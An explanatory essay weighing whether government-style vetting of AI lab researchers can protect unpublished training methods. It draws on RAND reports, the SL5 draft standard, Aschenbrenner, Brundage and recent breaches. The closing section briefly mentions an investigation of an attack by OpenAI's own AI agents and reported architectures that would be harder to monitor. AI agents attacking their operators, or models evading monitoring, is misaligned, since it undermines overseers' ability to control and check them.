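# Whether researchers who hold algorithmic secrets at AI labs can be usefully vetted

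## What algorithmic secrets are, who holds them and what vetting is

An algorithmic secret is an unpublished technique, design or piece of know-how that makes AI systems better or cheaper to build. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable models, hold many such secrets, such as recipes for training runs, choices of model architecture and knowledge of what failed. Their employees need this knowledge to do their work, and they keep it when they change jobs. Vetting means checking people before trusting them with sensitive information. Governments have long done this, and the best-known result is the security clearance, a formal decision that a person may see classified information. Whether vetting would help at an AI company depends on how the company's secrets get out and what a background check can find.

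### What counts as a secret

RAND, an American research organisation, uses the term "algorithmic insight". Its paper *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a novel technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves an AI system's efficiency, performance or ease of deployment. The definition excludes computing power, raw datasets and finished models. It also excludes public general knowledge, such as backpropagation (the standard method by which a neural network learns from its errors), unless a company has built that knowledge into a proprietary implementation. Insights can be public; an algorithmic secret is one that its owner has kept unpublished.

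RAND sorts insights by the stage of a model's life at which they apply. In pretraining, the long first stage, a model learns from an enormous body of text. A typical pretraining insight is a rule for dividing a fixed amount of computing between a larger model and more data. Post-training then refines the model, usually at much lower cost. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and further training steers the model towards the ones they preferred. Inference is running the finished model for its users. One inference insight is speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model drafts the next few words and the large model checks them, so the answer arrives sooner.

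All of these examples are now in the open literature. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues imagine an adversary who had obtained the human-feedback method while it was still secret. The method would not have given the adversary a model to run, but the adversary could have used it to make every language model it trained afterward far more usable.

Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power that language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, which is a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, each year. At that rate, a developer whose methods are one year out of date needs nearly three times as much computing power for the same result, and a developer two years behind needs about eight times as much. This rate is an average for the whole field, and it doesn't measure how much of the gain any one company kept to itself.

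Knowing what failed is valuable in itself. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that the computing for the final training run of its V3 model cost $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and ablation experiments, in which engineers change or remove one component at a time to see what it contributes. Someone who knows how such experiments came out can skip many of them.

### One recipe in three forms

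It can be hard to say where a secret is, as with a training recipe. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use a hypothetical recipe in their scenarios. It is a combination of techniques and settings that lets a company train models to a given level with much less computing power than its competitors need.

As code, the recipe is perhaps tens of thousands of lines of scripts and configuration files in a repository. A thief has to copy those files, and the company can restrict which accounts have access, log downloads and investigate unusual ones.

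The written recipe is a much shorter document that sets out the chosen settings and the analysis behind them. In the scenario, a researcher on the data team wants to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the training data. She asks a colleague, who pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel open to dozens of employees, and she downloads it to her laptop. Nobody has acted in bad faith, but the company can no longer tell how many copies exist.

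The recipe exists in memory as whatever its developers can recall and explain. Nobody memorises tens of thousands of lines of code, but a developer may well remember the central idea, the settings that mattered and the approaches that wasted time. Some of her knowledge is tacit, meaning that she learned it by doing and cannot fully write it down. An outsider can get this form of the recipe by talking to her or hiring her. When she resigns, the company can close her accounts and collect her laptop the same afternoon, but it cannot take back what she remembers.

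Many people besides researchers also hold algorithmic secrets. Engineers need to know a technique to implement it, and so, often, do the staff who run the infrastructure, some of whom are contractors. Executives see it in presentations, and former employees know older versions of it. A vetting scheme for research staff alone would miss many of these people.

### Secrets and model weights compared

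Besides algorithmic secrets, a thief might want an AI developer's model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. An earlier RAND report, *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), sets out five security levels for protecting them. From the second level up, a developer keeps its weights only on servers and never on laptops. A similar rule would be impractical for algorithmic secrets, because people have to discuss them in order to use them.

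| | Algorithmic secret | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Size | From a few sentences to tens of thousands of lines of code | A very large file, impractical to pass on by talk or photograph |
| Location | Code, documents, messages, screens and people's memories | Servers that the developer can list and lock down |
| Number of holders | Everyone who needs the idea for their work, and former staff | Potentially few, since staff can use a model without a copy of its weights |
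| Can the owner revoke access? | To files, yes; to memory, no | Yes, unless someone has already copied the file |
| Can a thief use it at once? | Only with computing power, data and skilled engineers | Yes, on suitable hardware |

A thief can apply a stolen method to each new model, whereas stolen weights provide only one model, which newer ones will overtake. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore consider some insights more valuable strategically than any single model. Using a method takes computing power and engineers, which limits who can profit from it directly. A stolen pretraining recipe is most useful to a state or a well-funded company, though a poorer thief could sell it to one. Post-training and inference techniques are cheaper to apply, and a small team could use them to strengthen a model that is free to download.

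Model weights can reveal some of the techniques used to produce them, so a developer that vetted every employee but guarded its servers badly could still lose algorithmic secrets.

### What makes a secret easy to lose and worth stealing

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use four properties to describe how exposed a secret is, including complexity, access and medium. Complexity is the amount of information in the secret. One person can memorise a trick that fits into a few sentences, but an intricate engineering system is hard to steal in full. Access is the number of people who need the secret for their jobs, each of whom could reveal it. Medium is where the secret is found, which determines how it could be stolen, for example by breaking into a repository, pointing a camera at a whiteboard or talking to an expert.

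The remaining property, observability, is how easily outsiders can work out the secret from the product. Competitors could easily see that other developers had built reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and could start imitating them. A subtle training trick, however, may leave no visible sign. Vetting employees can help protect only secrets that are hard to observe, because competitors can learn the others from the product.

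A secret's value to whoever obtains it also depends on its transferability and shelf life. Transferability is how readily the technique works on other models, hardware and tasks. Shelf life is how long the advantage lasts, which can be weeks or years. The advantage can end because a better technique replaces the old one or because somebody else discovers the same thing independently. If it lasts only weeks, even perfect vetting protects little, because competitors would soon have caught up.

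The RAND team sees no strong correlation between how valuable a secret is and how easy it is to defend. Its example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. The idea is compact, and participants in a RAND workshop said that something like it could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

That is expert opinion, not a record of leaks. RAND consulted 20 specialists in and around its May 2025 workshop, most of whom worked in security. It lists three as experts in human intelligence attacks, which work through people, and one as an expert in AI research. Their judgement deserves more weight on how spies approach a target than on how much of a method a competitor could rebuild from one conversation, which is a question about research practice.

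### How vetting works

Vetting means checking a person's background, ties and conduct before and during access to sensitive information. An employer can do much of this alone: before hiring someone, it can confirm their identity and past employment, call referees and buy a commercial background check. RAND's framework recommends such screening for relevant roles from the third of its five security levels upwards, the first level meant to withstand insiders. That level also includes random checks of workspaces and devices, and software that learns each user's normal behaviour and flags departures from it, such as opening repositories the user never needed before.

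The United States government's vetting process is much more thorough. *The Personnel Vetting Process*, a RAND guide for applicants by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, divides it into up to six steps, depending on the post.

1. An agency or a cleared contractor makes a conditional job offer and, where the post requires it, sponsors the person for a clearance.
2. The applicant fills in a long questionnaire and in many cases gives fingerprints. False or missing answers can lead to refusal.
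3. The agency runs first checks on identity, citizenship and credit and searches federal financial and law enforcement databases. It may then grant interim access, which it can withdraw at any time.
4. An investigator verifies the answers, searches records and, for the more sensitive posts, interviews the applicant and people who know the applicant.
5. An adjudicator, a trained official at the hiring or sponsoring agency, reads the file and decides whether the person is eligible.
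6. The agency enrols the person in continuous vetting.

The investigator is usually from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which conducts more than 95 per cent of federal background investigations. According to DCSA's *Investigations & Clearance Process*, the agency may search the records of courts, police forces, employers, schools and creditors, and may ask friends, co-workers, landlords, family and neighbours about the applicant's character and conduct. *What DCSA Actually Does*, a post on a recruitment blog for cleared workers, cites government figures for the second quarter of the 2026 fiscal year. Excluding the slowest tenth, initial investigations averaged 44 days for moderate-risk positions and 57 days for high-risk ones, against goals of 15 and 45 days. These risk tiers cover the whole federal workforce and correspond only loosely to levels of clearance.

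Adjudicators decide clearances under the 13 guidelines of Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD-4), in force since June 2017. Compass Rose Legal Group's *Adjudicative Guidelines (SEAD 4)* lists allegiance to the United States, foreign influence and foreign preference first, followed by matters such as personal conduct, finances and alcohol. The directive sets out circumstances that raise a concern and others that mitigate it, so the decision is a judgement of risk. Walsh and colleagues note that one agency may accept an issue that another would not, and that some agencies also require a polygraph or a psychological examination.

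To read classified information, a person needs a favourable decision, a clearance from the sponsoring agency and a need to know that particular information. The clearance level (Confidential, Secret or Top Secret) reflects the damage that disclosure could do. Until recently, clearance holders went five to ten years between investigations. Continuous vetting replaces that interval with automated checks on terrorism, foreign travel, suspicious financial activity, criminal activity, credit, public records and information specific to the agency. Holders update their questionnaire every five years and must report worrying behaviour by themselves or a colleague.

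### What a company can do alone

An AI developer cannot put its researchers through the government's clearance process on its own initiative. Individuals cannot apply for a clearance, and their official duties must require access to classified information. ClearanceJobs' *What are the steps to getting a security clearance?* describes the usual route for defence work: a cleared contractor identifies an employee who needs such access, and its security officer submits the request. The company must hold a clearance before its staff get access, according to another trade guide, *How to Sponsor an Employee for a Clearance*. A developer with classified government contracts can therefore sponsor the people who work on them. But a training recipe that a company invents for its own products is ordinarily private property, and knowing it does not entitle a researcher to a clearance.

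The government would have to agree to sponsor or check people for a new purpose before its vetting could cover algorithmic secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues ask for cleared personnel "or an equivalent verification process" only at their highest level, which would also bar most foreign nationals from access. They expect that a company might need official help to arrange this vetting.

Federal agencies can search law enforcement, terrorism and financial-crime records that a private employer has no general right to consult. The employer can see things the agencies cannot, such as which engineer opened which repository last night, or whether someone who has just resigned is downloading files unrelated to their current work. Most of a company's own measures therefore monitor how people handle files, while the government's checks focus more on loyalty, foreign ties and exploitable weaknesses.

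### Deliberate theft and benign diffusion

Secrets get out in ways that differ by intent. Deliberate theft means knowingly taking a secret for oneself, a rival or a foreign state. The thief may have joined the company to steal, or may have given in later to money, ideology, seduction or threats. Benign diffusion is the spread of know-how through job moves, talk and publication without intent to steal. A researcher who joins a competitor and avoids a mistake she saw her last employer make has spread know-how, perhaps without ever thinking of it as a secret. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe the same about former employees in general.

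Elicitation falls between the two. An intelligence officer poses as a fellow researcher and draws out sensitive details in a friendly conversation, perhaps over dinner at a conference, and the person supplying them doesn't realize that the officer is stealing information. RAND's experts ranked human intelligence as the highest-priority threat and emphasized employees who accidentally give things away in conversations and presentations.

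The distinction matters because vetting examines the person who holds the secret. It may find someone with divided loyalties or debts that make a bribe tempting, but an honest, solvent and talkative researcher would pass every step described above. Training and habits of discretion may reduce careless talk, but they are separate from vetting and have their own cost.

Good intentions also don't determine where a secret ends up. Know-how that moves innocently to a second company may then reach a hostile state through theft or another innocent move. But much diffusion never reaches anyone hostile. It reduces the original owner's lead and may benefit everyone else, which is why the RAND report calls the merits of diffusion "highly contested" and takes no side. A government that vetted researchers to stop all diffusion would be protecting commercial advantage at public expense. Keeping secrets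 from parties that would use them to do harm is a narrower aim and easier to defend.

### Three tests of usefulness

To be useful, vetting must first lower the chance that a secret reaches a hostile party. Suppose, with invented figures, that employees acting deliberately cause half of all such losses and that vetting prevents one in five of those. Total losses then fall by a tenth, because vetting doesn't affect the other half, which comes from hacking, elicitation and innocent job moves. The effect of vetting therefore depends on the share of losses that deliberate insiders cause as well as on the detection rate, and a modest rate can be worth having if such insiders are the main route.

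Vetting must also reduce the risk enough to justify the burden it imposes. If *p* is the chance of loss without vetting, *q* the chance with it, *L* the harm from a loss and *C* the full burden of the scheme, vetting is worthwhile only if (*p* − *q*) × *L* exceeds *C*. The burden includes fees, delays and the loss of researchers who leave or never apply. When RAND's experts discussed the strictest measures, some stressed the need for security and others the high burden. Neither group generally disputed the other's point, but they differed on whether the security was worth the burden in a particular organisation.

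Finally, even if vetting passes the first two tests, it must protect secrets better than other uses of the same money and effort. A company could instead let fewer people know each secret, secure its servers or try to keep its best researchers from leaving. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' central principle is to divide knowledge among separate groups, and they describe cleared personnel as a more direct but "still imperfect" defence against an agent planted by a foreign state.

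## The case for government-standard vetting of researchers

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for vetting AI researchers to government standards in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). Harris and Harris extended it in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which they wrote for their company, Gladstone AI, after interviewing more than 100 specialists. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) contains draft rules that a company could adopt.

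Aschenbrenner and the Harrises think that AI systems far more capable than people may arrive within years, and that the first country to control them will have a decisive military advantage. The argument for vetting does not require claims this strong.

1. Unpublished training methods are worth a great deal to a hostile state that wants to catch up.
2. Such a state will try to get them through people, because a short conversation can carry the essential part.
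3. Few enough people know the details for someone to check and monitor each of them closely.
4. Government-standard vetting would stop some of these people from passing the details on, and companies cannot do it as well alone.
5. The protection is worth what it costs in speed, money and privacy.

Governments should therefore vet these people or help companies to do so.

Aschenbrenner wanted companies to protect algorithmic secrets before model weights because the threat to the secrets was more immediate. He thought the weights of GPT-4 would have done little for China in 2024 without the methods used to train the model. But companies were already developing the methods for much stronger systems, and a thief could take those right away. He expected developers to run short of training text, and he thought the ways around the shortage, such as reinforcement learning and machine-generated data,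 would matter as much as the language model itself had. He warned that without better security, American companies would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months.

That period ended in June 2026. Some of what he hoped to keep secret had already become public in January 2025, when DeepSeek published its own paper on training a reasoning model by reinforcement learning. Whether or not leaked American know-how helped, vetting a lab's staff in San Francisco cannot stop a company in China from making a discovery itself and publishing it.

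### What a stolen secret is worth

The case for vetting usually starts from the rate at which better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given result, a factor of about 2.8 a year. If a training run costs $1 billion with last year's methods, a developer who obtains a full year's worth of better methods can get the same result for about $350 million, or spend the full $1 billion and get a result that would have cost $2.8 billion with last year's methods.

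This estimate covers 2012 to 2023, and for most of that time researchers published their methods. The result also depends heavily on the current rate of progress. If a year's progress now only halves the computing needed, the $1 billion run still costs $500 million, and if it cuts the need tenfold, the run costs $100 million. The calculation also assumes that the thief gets everything the field learned in a year, which is far more than one secret, and would otherwise have learned none of it.

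Aschenbrenner used a slightly faster rate, half an order of magnitude (about 3.2 times) a year, and counted separately the gains from making finished models more useful. He expected American companies to be years ahead if they kept their secrets, and thought such a lead would be equivalent to having 10 to 100 times as much computing power. At his rate, methods improve by a factor of 10 in two years and 100 in four, so the higher figure is right only if a rival goes four years without finding the same methods or equivalent ones. He also compared the leaks with American export controls on chips, which he thought might triple the cost of computing for Chinese developers. A leak of methods that made computing three times as effective would cancel out that increase.

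Harris and Harris report that the current and former researchers they interviewed generally believed some individual insights could make training ten times more efficient, and that one expert could explain such an insight to another in ten minutes. The whole field has historically taken more than two years to gain a factor of ten, so ideas of that size must be rare. Their example is DeepSeek's V3 model, in which they credit three fairly simple techniques with a gain of more than ten times. But DeepSeek found those techniques itself and then published them. It was also well funded, and analysts cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put its total hardware spending at well over $500 million.

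Even after these deductions, a method that saves hundreds of millions of dollars on one run, and keeps saving money on later ones, is worth an intelligence service's time. The claim that algorithmic secrets are valuable is the best-supported part of the argument. Whether a particular secret is worth protecting depends much more on how soon others will have it.

### Why the advocates look at people first

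Aschenbrenner wrote that in 2024 thousands of people at AI companies had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checking or internal separation, and that researchers talked shop at parties. He added that a Chinese laboratory could offer any of them $100 million to change sides. Harris and Harris say they were receiving updates on proprietary training runs as early as 2020, when they were still independent researchers. They found that security had improved by 2025 but remained far too weak to resist a state.

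The Harrises are most worried about coercion. Intelligence professionals told them that the Chinese government pressures researchers abroad through their family and property in China. By their account, the pressure starts with small punishments, such as limiting a relative's medical care or career, and can escalate to confiscation, imprisonment or physical intimidation in the United States. The targets include some American citizens of Chinese origin. A senior researcher at one leading company told the Harrises that well over half of the researchers at such companies were born abroad, and that a fairly high share of employees were Chinese nationals.

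Most of this comes from people the Harrises do not name, so outsiders cannot check it. They also cite an unnamed former defence official for their most alarming conclusion, that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company. The public evidence is thinner. Both they and Aschenbrenner point to the prosecution of a former Google engineer over AI trade secrets, which shows that deliberate theft happens but not how common it is.

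If the account of coercion is right, it changes what an investigator should look for. A researcher may be entirely loyal when she is hired and give in three years later when her brother loses his job. A background check can establish that she has a brother in China, but not how she would respond to pressure. A rule that excluded everyone with relatives there would exclude many people whom no intelligence service will ever approach. The Harrises accept that Chinese researchers have been invaluable to American AI, and they want a way to vet and hire foreign researchers rather than a ban.

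RAND's expert exercise gives some independent support for prioritising personnel security. Its final catalogue lists 44 routes of attack, six of them new since RAND's earlier study of model weights, and two of those six are elicitation and former employees. Before a two-day workshop in May 2025, the researchers asked participants which routes were feasible and which defences worked. They converted the yes-or-no ratings into five-point scores and compared the strength of the attackers with that of the defences. They also interviewed eight experts at greater length.

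Participants ranked human intelligence as the top threat and thought that even the weakest class of attacker could exploit former employees. RAND defines this class as roughly one person with limited security expertise, several days, a budget of up to $1,000 and no existing access to the company. This is plausible because that budget would cover several dinners with a former employee.

These judgements of feasibility don't show how often each route has led to a loss, and not all of them support vetting. Participants thought any attacker could also use exposed passwords, exploit wrongly configured systems or tamper with outside software, and a clearance prevents none of these. Former employees are approached after the company has stopped monitoring them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest addressing this risk with nondisclosure agreements, screening on departure and a clear explanation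 of the consequences of sharing.

RAND's framework describes what a company would probably need to protect a certain secret from a certain attacker, but RAND does not recommend that companies vet their researchers to a government standard. The fourth of the framework's five levels includes strict rules on foreign travel, a duty to report relationships, and compulsory holidays, during which a colleague may notice something odd in the absent person's work. The fifth adds cleared personnel. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who co-wrote both RAND reports, goes further, speaking for himself, and proposes a national programme to reach the top level, with personnel security as one of its five parts.

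### How many people, and who would check them

Vetting thousands of employees to the standard of an intelligence agency would be slow and unpopular. Aschenbrenner argued that far fewer people would need this vetting. Many people may need to know the general idea behind a breakthrough, but probably only dozens at any one company need the details of how to implement it. The company could "vet, silo, and intensively monitor" those people.

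The estimate is his own, and he applied it to one breakthrough at a time. A company with 20 important secrets and 40 people behind each would have 800 people to vet, or fewer if the groups overlapped. The estimate also depends on the general idea being worth little by itself. That is plausible for an intricate training pipeline, but some of the most valuable ideas in the field take only a few sentences to explain.

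Aschenbrenner thought private measures would be enough against ordinary commercial espionage. His model was quantitative trading firms, which make money from secret methods of predicting prices. People in that business told him that an hour's conversation with a competitor could destroy their firm's advantage, yet the firms keep their secrets. This comparison weakens the case for government-standard vetting, since trading firms manage without it. But Aschenbrenner did not expect private measures to be enough once China put billions of dollars and thousands of people into spying on AI companies.

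He wanted much stricter measures to protect against a state using its full capabilities: clearances with regular integrity tests, constant monitoring, limits on researchers' freedom to leave, and all research done in rooms built to government specifications for handling secret intelligence. He argued that only a government has the authority to investigate employees so deeply and to threaten them with prison for leaking. Such penalties might also deter people whom no investigator would have identified as a risk.

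The Harrises agree that the government must be involved but think poorly of its current methods. National security professionals told them that the Top Secret process is too slow and overlooks information that anyone could buy or look up, including online criminal marketplaces, phone advertising data and foreign-language sources. One expert in background checks said that a criminal record in one county may not be found if the person moves across the country. The Harrises want private firms to carry out better checks and the government to certify the results. An executive order would let AI companies hire and dismiss people based on those checks without being sued for wrongful termination.

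The people who argue hardest for vetting "to government standard" do not think the existing standard is good enough. Extending today's clearances to AI companies would not give the Harrises the programme they want, and the benefits they expect from a better process are still a prediction.

Vetting also creates a new secret to protect. Aschenbrenner lists the theft of 22 million security clearance files from the United States government among the things foreign states have achieved. Such files record debts, relatives and past mistakes, which is what a recruiter of spies wants to know. If one database held a file on each leading AI researcher, a thief who could read it would know whom to approach and how.

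### The SL5 standard as a private substitute

The most detailed attempt to do this without the state comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 and named after the highest of RAND's five security levels for model weights. In the talk *Security* (2025), one of its two leaders described it as about 40 people from across the industry who wanted to give American companies the option of reaching that level within three years. By March 2026, when it issued version 0.1 of its standard, it had a technical group of 100. The contributors it thanks in the document include security chiefs and staff from OpenAI and Anthropic, though it says this does not imply endorsement.

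Thiergart and colleagues assume the opponent is a state's top-priority operation, comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Under their rules, a company assigns every position one of five sensitivity levels. All staff fill in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the government's questionnaire for clearance applicants but checked only against sources that a private employer may lawfully use. The checks and obligations increase with the sensitivity level.

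| Sensitivity level | Checks and monitoring | What the employee agrees to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Background form, periodic criminal checks, account audits | Standard nondisclosure agreement and monitoring |
| 3 | Background form, closer monitoring | Also to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Also interviews with the employee and with referees | Also to give notice of travel and share control of critical operations with a colleague |
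| 5 | Also intensive monitoring of work on the most restricted systems | Also to follow special rules for custodians of model weights and accept restrictions after leaving |

The company rescreens people every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest, and also when someone moves to a more sensitive role or monitoring turns up a warning sign. Only people at level 5 may enter the most secure areas unescorted, and at least two of them must be present at all times.

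This is close to the government's model in form, and it repeats screening more often than the government used to for clearance holders, who waited five to ten years. But it has a gap in protecting algorithmic secrets. The draft counts research that would help an adversary build comparable models among the assets to protect, but it assigns levels by a person's access to the models and to critical infrastructure. The top level is for custodians of weights, so a researcher who knows a training recipe but never handles the weights could be placed well below it. A company using the standard to protect such recipes would need to assign levels by what people know as well as by which systems they can access.

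Thiergart and colleagues call their scheme the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances, but they doubt that it is strong enough. They write that private vetting is "inherently limited" and that companies may need classified contracts, shared government information or new legislation to meet the threat. They single out three unresolved questions: whether private vetting can suffice, how to screen foreign citizens to an equivalent standard, and whether privacy laws in California and Illinois would permit the monitoring. California's laws matter a good deal because many frontier researchers work in San Francisco.

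### What the US government has offered

In June 2026 the American government took a step towards filling that gap. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders the Secretaries of War and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to help secure the most advanced AI technology. They have 120 days, until autumn 2026, to do this through the NSA's AI Security Center. The partnerships may include sharing intelligence on threats, rehearsing attacks, joint security research, better protection of data centres, and "assisting with personnel vetting".

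The partnerships "may include" help with vetting, so officials could comply with the memorandum without offering any. A company can decline, and the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* describes the effort as voluntary. The memorandum does not specify which employees officials would help to vet or what records they could search. Officials must act within existing law and available funds, and no company gains a legal right to their help. Still, the memorandum lists vetting private AI staff as something agencies may help with, which could ease the sponsorship problem for companies whose secrets are not classified.

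Legislators have shown interest too. ClearanceJobs describes a provision on AI security that covers insider threats and clearance decisions, along with cybersecurity, counterintelligence and the protection of model weights. The site compares these measures to the way the government already secures classified programmes, though as a recruitment site for cleared workers it has an obvious interest in that comparison. Listing these topics in a bill also does not establish a procedure for clearing researchers.

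A middle course would leave the decisions with companies. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, suggests designing clearance-like systems for AI companies outside the classified world. The AI Security Center would give companies usable intelligence on insider threats, and companies would employ security officers who know how clearance decisions work. This would avoid classifying commercial research, but the person deciding whom to trust would be a company officer who may never see the government's files.

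### Computing power, engineers and speed

One objection to vetting is that a stolen recipe is useless without the chips to run it and engineers who understand it. This is a good objection when the thief is a small group, at least for pretraining methods, but a much weaker one when the thief is a large state, because an efficiency gain multiplies the computing power the thief already has. A method that cuts costs by 65 per cent saves $6.5 million on a $10 million budget and $650 million on a $1 billion budget. If export controls have left a state short of chips, it has a particular reason to want methods that need fewer. Aschenbrenner also feared that China could eventually build more data centres than the United States, in which case theft would supply the methods it lacked.

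The objection is partly right, since a lack of computing power limits what a rival can do with stolen methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computing power used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year. Combined with the gains from better methods, the yearly improvement is about fourteenfold. A rival one year behind on both that steals the year's methods would still have a fifth of the computing power, and could close that gap only with more chips. But a hostile state that lacks engineers can hire the researcher instead of copying her notes, which gives it both the methods and someone who has used them.

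The other common complaint is that strict security would slow American companies so much that they would lose their lead anyway. Aschenbrenner replied that progress at 90 per cent of full speed, kept secret, is better for the country than progress at full speed that rivals steal at once. He saw a collective action problem: a company that accepts a 10 per cent slowdown alone falls behind its competitors, while the benefit goes to the whole country, so no company will accept one unless all must. If he is right about the incentives, the government has a reason to set a common rule even if its investigators are no better than private ones.

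He compares perfect secrecy with total loss, but real choices lie in between. Suppose a company's lead grows only by the share of its progress that rivals do not obtain. If *s* is the slowdown and *f* is the share that leaks, the lead grows in proportion to (1 − *s*)(1 − *f*). If everything leaks today, almost any improvement justifies a 10 per cent slowdown. If half leaks, the measures must bring the share below about 44 per cent to make up for that slowdown. If only a tenth leaks, even perfect secrecy would do no more than offset it.

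Vetting that prevented one loss in ten, as in the invented example earlier, would reduce a leak of 50 per cent to 45 per cent. That would justify a slowdown of 5 per cent, but not quite one of 10 per cent. Aschenbrenner's 10 per cent was an illustration for security measures in general, and vetting alone might slow work less. But the calculation shows how much his case depends on the belief that nearly everything is already leaking. Someone who thinks that American companies keep most of their important methods secret should ask for a scheme that slows work less, or for better evidence that this one would catch people.

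## The case that vetting cannot hold knowledge

Miles Brundage gives the fullest sceptical account in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, an essay he wrote in early 2025 after leaving OpenAI. He is optimistic about protecting model weights but not algorithmic secrets, because a person can remember a secret and pass it on in a sentence or two. He expects protecting a large share of these secrets would cost too much. He also calls clearances for everyone at the frontier companies "not viable", because they depend on so many people who are not American citizens.

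Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agrees that the secrets are small. He spoke of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code" at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* in March 2025, but concluded that American companies needed more government help against espionage.

### Many people know a secret, and any of them can leave

A company earns nothing from a training recipe until its staff apply it, and applying it widely means telling more people. Suppose, with invented figures, each person who knows a secret has a 0.5 per cent chance each year of passing it to a hostile party, independently of the others. With 40 holders, the chance that at least one leaks it within a year is 18 per cent. With 800 holders, it is 98 per cent. If vetting cuts each person's chance by a fifth, those chances fall to 15 and 96 per cent. Vetting would have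 to work far better than that to make much difference in the larger group.

Brundage adds that people move between AI companies all the time and take secrets with them. Vetting can affect whom a company hires or trusts, but it cannot stop someone who passes every check from accepting a better offer. California refuses to enforce nearly all noncompete agreements, which bar a departing employee from working for a competitor. Rivals can also hire several people at once, as Google did in 2025 when it recruited executives from the coding company Windsurf in a $2.4 billion deal, according to Mint's *As AI race heats up, so does battle for talent* (2026).

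### Other people find the same idea

Even a secret that nobody passes on may not last. Brundage wrote that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in large pretrained models refined by reinforcement learning. He pointed to DeepSeek's reasoning model, which used an approach similar to one OpenAI had demonstrated a few months earlier.

In *Lock Down the Labs*, the security chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner had predicted that a few American companies would pull far ahead now that companies had stopped publishing their methods. He thought they had stayed close because everyone used to publish. The short leads Brundage described count against that prediction, but they don't explain why the companies stayed close. Vetting would have changed little if competitors were discovering the methods themselves or hiring each other's staff, but if they were stealing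 the methods, the short leads are a reason for more security.

Vetting does more for a secret that nobody else is about to find. Suppose, again with invented figures, that deliberate theft by insiders would expose a secret once every two years on average, and that all other routes together, including rediscovery, would expose it once a year. If each route works at random and at a steady rate, the secret lasts eight months on average, and vetting that prevents one theft in five adds about 17 days. If the other routes would instead take four years on average, the secret lasts 16 months and the same vetting adds two and a half months.

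### Leaks that involve no disloyalty

Hackers may not need help from anyone inside the company. According to a Reuters report of November 2026, carried by NDTV, an outsider broke into OpenAI in 2023 and took details about its GPT-4 model. OpenAI said the hacker reached only message channels open to the whole company.

In July 2026, three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI broke into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees with the help of an Anthropic model. The firm said they reached some internal systems, including a large code repository, though OpenAI says it keeps much of its most sensitive work elsewhere. Other independent researchers told the New York Times that they had found bugs that let them read employees' internal communications (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman 2026, *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*). These researchers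 reported their findings to OpenAI, so their work shows what a thief could do rather than how much thieves have taken. Vetting OpenAI's own researchers would not have stopped any of these intrusions.

The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Aschenbrenner quotes, assumed without evidence that China had already penetrated every American AI lab. He suggested that a spy could bribe the cleaners to plug devices into laptops. Vetting only researchers would miss the cleaners, but this is a reason to vet more people and secure the computers, which Aschenbrenner also wanted.

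### The argument for open diffusion

Some people object to the secrecy itself. When physicists debated in 1939 whether to withhold their work on nuclear fission, Niels Bohr insisted that secrecy must never enter physics. AI research also developed in universities, where people discussed their methods openly, and many researchers still think openness speeds progress and reduces mistakes.

The computer security field has long opposed the idea that hiding how a system works protects it from attack, and *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) applies this view to AI. Outsiders who can examine a design can find its flaws, which is a good reason to be open about how a finished AI system works but a weaker reason to publish training recipes. A locksmith can publish a lock's design because the key stays secret, but a company that publishes a cheaper training method gives away the valuable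 part.

The case for openness is stronger in safety research. Amodei said that Anthropic had published all its work on mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, so that others could benefit. He also wanted the government to help protect training secrets. A company can do both as long as it can tell safety research apart from training secrets.

A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows how hard that can be. The company fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and said they had violated its policies on sensitive information. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, an independent evaluator the company had brought in to investigate an attack by its AI agents. The researchers said in a letter that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to the Associated Press'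 *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). He denied leaking intellectual property, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). OpenAI said it had not fired them for raising safety concerns and its investigation had found a more serious breach than their letter described, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. The company did not give details that would let outsiders judge.

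The three also denied being the source for a news article about new OpenAI architectures that would be harder to monitor, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. An unpublished architecture is an algorithmic secret, but outside safety researchers have good reason to ask about it if it affects whether anyone can check what a model is doing.

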